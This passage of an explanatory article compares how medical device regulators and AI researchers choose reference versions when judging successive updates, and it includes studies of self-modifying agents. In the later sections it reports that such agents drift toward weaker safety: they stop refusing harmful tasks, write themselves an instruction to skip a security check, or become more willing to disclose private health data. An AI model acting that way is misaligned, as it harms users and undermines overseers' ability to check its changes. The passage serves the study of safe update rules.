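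Ardaugh and colleagues concluded that the FDA had cleared a hip implant, the ASR, that nobody had ever shown to be safe and effective. According to their account, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, an Australian registry compared the ASR with all other conventional total hip replacements. After nine months, the comparison showed that patients with the ASR needed repeat surgery unusually often, and the problem then grew much worse.

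The 95 devices don't show whether hips got slightly worse at every step, as in biocreep, or whether the problem came from one bad change or a new combination of features. Substantial equivalence has no numerical margin like the one in a drug trial, and without measurements of how patients fared at each step, nobody could add up the losses. Registry data revealed the problem because they measured what happened to patients, which a comparison of designs can't do.

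### Changes to a company's own device

The FDA has a better rule for companies that modify a device they already sell. A company needs a new 510(k) if the modification could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it substantially changes the device's intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule to changes other than software changes, which have their own guidance.

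Each time a company changes a device, it should compare the result with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), not with the version just before the change. Suppose a company changes a pump's casing one year, its tubing the next and its battery the year after, and none of these changes needs clearance on its own. In the third year, the company has to consider all three together. If their cumulative effect crosses the threshold for a new 510(k), the company should submit one. That submission should also describe the earlier changes to any features that the original application would have covered. When a company makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together.

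A change needs clearance if it could significantly improve or reduce safety. The FDA reviews expected improvements because it wants to check whether they really are improvements.

This resembles Anthropic's old rule of measuring progress from the last fully assessed model. But Anthropic's full assessment tested a model against absolute limits, while a 510(k) review usually compares a device with a predicate. Once the FDA clears the modified pump, that version becomes the reference for later changes. The FDA's rule stops small changes from accumulating unnoticed between clearances, but it doesn't limit the total change over many clearances.

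### Plans for updating AI devices

Software can change much more often than a hip implant. If a company had to apply for clearance every time it retrained a model, it might put off useful updates. A 2022 law therefore lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Some plans may allow software to install updates automatically.

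The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) uses both fixed and stepwise references. The 2024 version recommends tests that compare each modified device with the original device, without any of the planned changes, and with the last modified version. The company should also assess the cumulative impact of all the planned changes. If an update fails its tests and the company can't resolve the failure, it must not release the update.

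In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company wants to retrain software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. An update has to reduce false alarms significantly, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, can't fall below the original device's by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. If the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two points, an update that detects 87% is unacceptable even if its predecessor detected 88%. A plan can also delay an improvement. If the retrained software can predict instability before it begins, the company can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan didn't cover it.

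The law also requires a new device to be compared with the version of the earlier device that the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application. This prevents a company from building a chain out of updates that the FDA has never seen. In that later application, the FDA wants to know how the device now performs, but it doesn't intend to review again whether the changes made under the plan were adequate. The new predicate may therefore include changes that only the company has tested.

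Even a fixed reference doesn't prevent errors from accumulating over many tests. If each test has a 2.5% chance of approving an unacceptable update, a company that tries twenty such updates has about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device (2019)* simulated different rules for approving updates. Biocreep occurred regularly under rules that didn't control the error rate across the whole series. Two rules that did control it limited biocreep and approved most of the useful updates that would have been approved without that control.

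*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings (2020)* notes that the methods behind those guarantees assume the data come from the same distribution throughout, whereas patients and medical practice change. This assumption is similar to the constancy assumption in drug trials, but a software company can check it by running the original and the update on the same recent patient records and seeing whether the original still performs as well as it did when the FDA authorized it.

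A plan can cover only changes that the company can describe in advance. Describing them is difficult when the device is built on another company's language model, because that model may change without notice. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards.

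## Agents that rewrite their own instructions

The FDA's plans for AI devices assume that a company writes each update, but some AI agents now write their own. Such an agent usually keeps the same language model and changes what surrounds it, such as its instructions, its memory of earlier tasks, its tools and the order in which it works. The agent attempts some tasks, looks at what went wrong and proposes a change. A rule determines whether the change is kept. If it is, the modified agent attempts the next tasks and proposes the next change.

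The usual rule is to try the new version on a small set of test questions and keep it if the score goes up. This is a stepwise comparison with no margin, so if scores were exact, performance could never fall. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the rule on agents built from small Qwen2.5 models. In each round, a separate model proposed an edit to the agent's instructions, and the agent accepted the edit if it raised the score on the same 40 questions. Scores on 120 other questions showed whether each accepted edit had really helped. When no real improvement was available, the agents accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. At least 72% of those edits had not helped, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points.

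ZayxShawn's alternative tests the current and new versions on the same questions and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It keeps a running total that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right and by 0.5 whenever only the current version is. The agent adopts the edit if the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. With this rule, the agents adopted almost nothing when there was nothing to gain, and they still adopted a real improvement that ZayxShawn had planted. But the guarantee covers each edit separately, so an agent that tried 200 useless edits could adopt as many as ten on average. The rule also doesn't protect abilities that the test questions don't measure.

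### Safety loss over many rounds

An agent can become less safe even if all its experience comes from harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Agents built on seven models completed ordinary web and household tasks and stored notes on how they had done them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks. On one web benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven models got worse on all three benchmarks. The notes made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused, while adding other text of the same length had little effect.

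In another experiment, the agents kept adding notes as they worked, and Zhao and colleagues measured their safety every 20 steps. The attack success rate rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. After the early rise, comparing an agent with its version from 20 steps earlier would have shown little change, while comparing it with the starting agent would have shown the full loss of safety.

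*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a more gradual decline in models that train themselves, where self-training changes their weights as well as their behavior. Three models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps. Even in the first 200 steps, when the decline was fastest, their refusal rates fell by about a tenth of a percentage point per step on average. If the decline was smooth, a check that compared each step with the previous one and allowed a one-point drop would have passed all 500 steps.

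*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had modified themselves with unmodified copies, using three models and three kinds of modification. In 3,435 attempts each, the modified agents had 1,105 safety failures and the unmodified ones 833. The modified agents failed in 514 cases where the unmodified ones didn't, and the reverse happened in 242, so the safety outcome changed in 756 cases even though the totals differ by only 272. In all but one combination of model and modification, the modified agents also completed more tasks, so a rule based on task scores would probably have kept many of the changes.

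*SEABench* searches for tasks that expose failures, so its rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Still, *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of safety loss in many kinds of system, from changes to models, memory, tools and workflows. It treats as an open question whether an agent can stay safe over many rounds without human input.

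Sometimes a harmful change doesn't affect the score. In *DoppelVet*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested programs in a version of the Sushi world that Krakovna's group had used to study side effects. Four programs reached the goal in the same number of steps and earned the same reward, but two knocked the sushi off the belt. The researchers then took 464 starting programs in several such worlds through ten rounds of self-modification. Under the original acceptance rule, 30% of the runs became less safe at some point, but only 8% were still less safe at the end. Checking only the first and last programs would have missed about three quarters of the runs that became less safe.

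Duan and colleagues' method looks for an alternative change with the same score, runs both changes from the same state, and uses a language model to judge whether the proposed one is riskier. This cut the share of runs that became less safe from 30% to 0.4%, and none were less safe at the end. But because the method compares the proposed change with an alternative rather than with an earlier version of the agent, it can't measure how far the agent has changed. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the safer of two changes may still be unsafe.

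In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a self-improving coding system whose training tasks led it to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean ones. Comparing two successive versions that both had the instruction would not have revealed it. Pu and colleagues recommend testing the first, intermediate and latest versions on the same tasks, and repeatedly testing an unchanged copy to see how much scores vary by chance.

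### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Lonkar's proposal of November 2026, called Evidence-Governed Evolution (EGE), turns this kind of comparison into a rule for accepting changes. A candidate goes through these stages:

1. The agent proposes a change, and the system freezes the new version so that nobody can adjust it in response to the test results.
2. The new version and the versions it has to match answer fresh test questions that played no part in creating it.
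3. The new version must beat the current one by a set amount on at least one objective, and fall no more than a set margin below a fixed reference on every protected ability.
4. It must pass mandatory checks, such as limits on which tools it may use. A high score can't compensate for failing one.
5. It runs on a limited share of real work, and becomes permanent only if nothing goes wrong.

The comparisons with the fixed reference are non-inferiority tests like those used for medicines. Automated evaluators can overrate a new version, perhaps because of its style, so EGE takes a second sample. Both the evaluator and a more trusted procedure, such as a human panel, score this sample, and the rule corrects for the difference between their scores.

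EGE lets an operator replace an outdated reference, but the new reference must first pass a bridge test against the old one, again on fresh questions. Lonkar proves a limit on the total loss these replacements can allow.

Let Q(A) be version A's average score on one protected ability. The references, in order, are R₀, R₁ and so on up to R_K. Each replacement passed a bridge test with tolerance ρₖ, so

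Q(Rₖ₊₁) − Q(Rₖ) ≥ −ρₖ

The current version A passed its own test against the latest reference with margin ε, so

Q(A) − Q(R_K) ≥ −ε

Adding all of these inequalities cancels every reference except R₀ and leaves

Q(A) − Q(R₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_{K−1})

The total loss since the first reference is therefore at most the current margin plus the sum of the bridge tolerances. With an error budget of 5%, this bound holds with at least 95% probability for all the tests together, however many there are. The table shows the bound for thirty updates on a scale from 0 to 1, with every margin and tolerance set at 0.02.

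| Reference | Calculation | Largest permitted loss |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version, for every update | 30 × 0.02 | 0.60 |
| The original, never replaced | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The original, replaced three times after bridge tests | 0.02 + 3 × 0.02 | 0.08 |

Stepwise comparison is the extreme case, in which the reference changes after every update. The permitted loss depends on how often the reference changes, not on how many updates the agent makes in between.

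The tolerances can differ between bridge tests. If each test allowed half as much loss as the one before, starting at 0.01, the tolerances would add up to at most 0.02, and the total loss could never exceed 0.04. An ability that has clearly improved could pass a bridge test with zero tolerance. But smaller tolerances require much larger tests.

The rule also allows objectives that aren't on the protected list to get worse, because a new version has to improve on only one objective. If neither speed nor accuracy were protected, an agent with those two objectives could get slightly faster with every update while its accuracy collapsed. An operator who wants to keep an ability therefore has to protect it, even if it is already one of the agent's objectives.

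### The price in test samples

EGE's guarantee covers an unlimited number of tests, so the tests have to share a single error budget α. Test event j, which can be a new candidate or a bridge test, gets a small part of it. If each event tests R metrics, the allowance for each metric is

e = 3α / (π²j²R)

The same allowance applies separately to the main sample and to the sample that checks the evaluator. Let g be the distance between a version's true result and the pass mark. A version that really is good enough will almost certainly pass if the main sample has at least n questions and the evaluator check at least m, where

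n = 8 ln(1/e) / (λ²g²)

m = 32 ln(1/e) / ((1 − λ)²g²)

Here λ divides the allowance for uncertainty between the two samples. Lonkar gives figures for an error budget of 5%, three metrics, a distance of 0.10 and an even split.

| Test event | Main sample | Evaluator check | Total per metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16,913 | 67,651 | 84,564 |
| 10th | 31,650 | 126,597 | 158,247 |
| 100th | 46,386 | 185,543 | 231,929 |

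Every tenfold increase in the number of events adds about 74,000 samples. Rejected candidates also count as events, so if an agent proposes many bad changes, more samples are needed to approve a good one later.

The distance to the pass mark affects the sample size even more. If a new version is exactly as good as the reference and the margin is 0.02, the distance is also 0.02. This is a fifth of the distance in the table, so the test needs 25 times as many samples, or about 2.1 million for the first event and 4.8 million for the thirtieth, for each metric. Few developers could collect that many, especially if people have to score the evaluator check. If a program can mark every answer exactly, the evaluator check is unnecessary and the formula gives about 106,000 questions for the first event.

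These formulas assume the worst case. Two successive versions of an agent often give the same answer to most questions, and Lonkar notes that methods that account for the actual variation can need fewer samples. That would make EGE more practical, but a smaller margin would still require more samples.

### What the simulation tested

Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten candidates each. Each candidate was equally likely to raise the true score by 0.25 or to lower it by 0.10. In one condition, the evaluator overrated every candidate by 0.25, so a harmful change looked like a gain of 0.15. A rule without the evaluator correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the series. That is nearly every series that contained one, because about three would have had none by chance. EGE accepted no harmful candidates. With samples of 5,000, it rejected between a quarter and half of the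 good candidates, but with samples of 20,000 it accepted all of the good ones.

The correction works only if the second sample resembles the first. When Lonkar made the evaluator's bias 0.25 in the main sample but only 0.05 in the sample meant to measure it, EGE accepted harmful candidates in every series.

None of the simulated candidates changed the protected ability, so there was no decline for the fixed reference to detect. The results are therefore evidence about biased evaluators, not about drift. Lonkar says a study with a real agent is still needed and suggests comparing the full method with a version that protects abilities only against the current agent. That experiment would show how much the fixed reference adds in practice.

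The proof also requires every bridge test to use the same measure and the same mix of tasks. Suppose an assistant first handled email and now mostly handles bookings. A loss of 0.02 on the old tasks and another of 0.02 on the new ones don't add up to a loss of 0.04 on either. Rare disasters can also go unnoticed in an average, so Lonkar recommends separate hard limits on them.

### Requiring a gain at every step

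A stepwise reference can also avoid drift if every update has to bring a proven gain. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare each new version only with the current one. Their rule treats tasks the current agent fails separately from tasks it already does well. Suppose the agent fails 20% of the time, and its performance on the other 80% may change by up to 0.05 on average. In the worst case, that change is entirely a decline, which lowers overall performance by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The overall gain from the failed tasks must therefore exceed 0.04 plus an allowance for measurement error.

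Subtracting the possible losses leaves a guaranteed gain. Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, these gains add up over the whole series of updates, as long as the tests use suitable fresh data after each one. The steps add up as in Lonkar's proof, but here every step has to be a gain.

The rule can't approve any change once the agent's score is high enough. If the agent fails 10% of the time and measurement error takes up 0.02, the highest score at which the rule can approve a change is 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02, or 0.935. Above that, the agent has too few failures left for the gains from fixing them to outweigh the losses the rule has to assume. Cai and colleagues show that a rule using evidence about each candidate's actual losses can approve improvements above this limit.

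A more serious problem for safety is that only the average has to rise. Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks are requests it should refuse. If it stopped refusing them but gains on its other tasks added 0.03 to its average, the average would still rise by 0.01. Cai and colleagues also bound the total change in performance on individual tasks, but this bound grows with every update. A developer who cares about refusals would need to protect them separately.

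### A limit on risk in a health assistant

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report by the Kicker Research Team, tests a simpler rule for a personal health assistant. An update that encourages the assistant to take more initiative could also make it more willing to send private medical details to a stranger who asks for them by email. The assistant adopts new instructions only if their measured risk is no higher than the current version's and no higher than 0.1 in any category of violation. The first condition is stepwise and the second is an absolute limit. The new version must also be useful enough, and a confirmed failure on certain disclosure cases rules it out even after a repair.

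The team tried two deliberately risky edits on three models. The rule rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt them, twelve because of risk and eight because of usefulness. On Qwen3-14B, adopting the riskier edit directly would have raised the number of successful attacks from 21 to 55 out of 140. But every attempt used one of the same two edits, and the assistant adopted only one update, so the experiment can't show what would happen over a long series of updates. Rejecting updates also leaves existing weaknesses in place, including those that allowed the 21 successful attacks on the original instructions.

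The rule requires risk to be no higher than before, but a riskier version can pass because the rule compares measured rates without allowing for chance. Suppose the current version's true violation rate is 5%, the new version's is 6%, and each faces 75 simulated attacks. The new version would do at least as well as the current one nearly half the time. If the agent could submit the same change four times, the chance of at least one pass would be over 90%. Risk could therefore rise through a series of small increases that the rule is meant to prevent.

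The absolute limit stops this from going very far. With 75 attacks, a version with a true violation rate of 20% would have a measured rate of 10% or less only about 1% of the time, whatever the current version's rate. Risk could drift up to the limit and somewhat past it, but the test would probably detect a large excess. The limit doesn't prevent usefulness from declining, however. A version can pass the usefulness test with a slightly lower success rate if its costs are also lower, and these small losses could add up.

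In one test on GPT-5.6 Luna, a handwritten rule did as well as the whole procedure. A risky update led to violations in 9 of 84 attacks. An automatically repaired version had none, and neither did a version with a general rule about what the owner has to authorize. If a developer can state a requirement clearly, it makes sense to write it down rather than rely only on comparisons between versions.

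### A collection of old cases

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests an agent's changes to itself on its past work. When the agent's performance stalls or drops, the agent writes itself a new rule, such as checking a file's location before deleting it. The system replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases with the new rule. The rule has to improve the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failures, and no score in any replayed case may fall by 0.05 or more.

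This test rejected 383 rules, including 211 that fixed the problem they were written for but made something else worse. A system that checked only whether the original problem was fixed would have kept all 211. The true number of harmful rules is probably higher, because two protected cases can't reveal every side effect.

Since rules that work alone may conflict, the system also replays every case in its collection under all the current rules. It compares each case's new score with the one recorded when the case entered the collection. Each case therefore has its own fixed reference, but the references come from different dates. If the agent scored 0.90 on one kind of task in January and 0.70 by June, a case captured in June would only have to stay above 0.65. The references also don't rise when scores improve, so a case that entered at 0.60 and rose to 0.90 could fall most of the way back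 without failing the check.

Tayebati and colleagues found a decline that the replays did not show. They ran an unmodified copy of the agent on the same tasks in the same order, and measured the difference between the two agents' average scores in each quarter of the run. The modified agent's advantage with GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a set of office and app tasks, changed as follows.

| Quarter of the run | Advantage over the unmodified agent |
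|---|---|
| 1 | +0.017 |
| 2 | +0.009 |
| 3 | +0.006 |
| 4 | −0.016 |

Over the same period, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last. The agent may have had too much text to read, or some rules may have conflicted. The replays used only cases captured after a failure and tested for drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so they could easily miss a smaller loss spread over many tasks.

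This was the clearest decline among the five runs with enough data. Three of the others improved relative to the unmodified agent, and each run used only one random seed, so the evidence that rules become harmful as they accumulate is weak. But without the unmodified copy, the researchers couldn't have distinguished an agent that was getting worse from one that got harder tasks towards the end.

### Restoring an earlier version

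If an agent has changed for the worse, its operator may want to restore its earlier instructions. Tallam tested whether this also restores the agent's behavior. In a small first experiment, the original instructions asked for careful answers and the edited ones for quick, decisive answers. The agent also stored memories of conversations in which users preferred speed. Another model then rated how far the agent's advice on five difficult workplace decisions reflected the quick, decisive style.

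The rating was 2.0 with the original instructions and 7.0 with the edited instructions and the memories. When Tallam restored the original instructions but left the memories, the rating fell only to 5.4. By this measure, 68% of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0)). But an agent that remembers its users want quick answers has a reason to be quick, whatever its instructions used to be. The experiment didn't include an agent that had the same memories but had always kept its original instructions, so it can't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the users.

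Tallam then ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and three random seeds. This time Tallam measured how far each answer was in meaning from the answer an unmodified agent gave. After Tallam restored the instructions, the answers were on average still 78% as far away as they had been before the restoration with GPT-4o mini, and 80% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

These percentages may not show that the old behavior persisted because, as Tallam acknowledges, any extra text in the prompt might have changed the answers. The pilot's design makes this explanation more likely, since the "memories" were fifty technical questions with short answers, written in advance, and contained nothing the agent had learned under the edited instructions. An agent that had never had those instructions would have received the same input. GPT-4o mini's answers were also shorter with the memories,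 averaging 575 characters after the restoration compared with 1,580 for the unmodified agent, so the model may have copied the memories' style. Tallam plans a larger study that also clears the memory.

An operator who restores only an agent's instructions hasn't restored the agent, because its memory is still different. Memory can also be hard to restore. The Kicker team deleted a travel itinerary from its assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. The original conversation was still stored, and after the assistant had been idle for eleven minutes, an entry with the itinerary reappeared. A usable fixed reference for an agent therefore has to include its memory, its tools and the records from which it can rebuild deleted entries.
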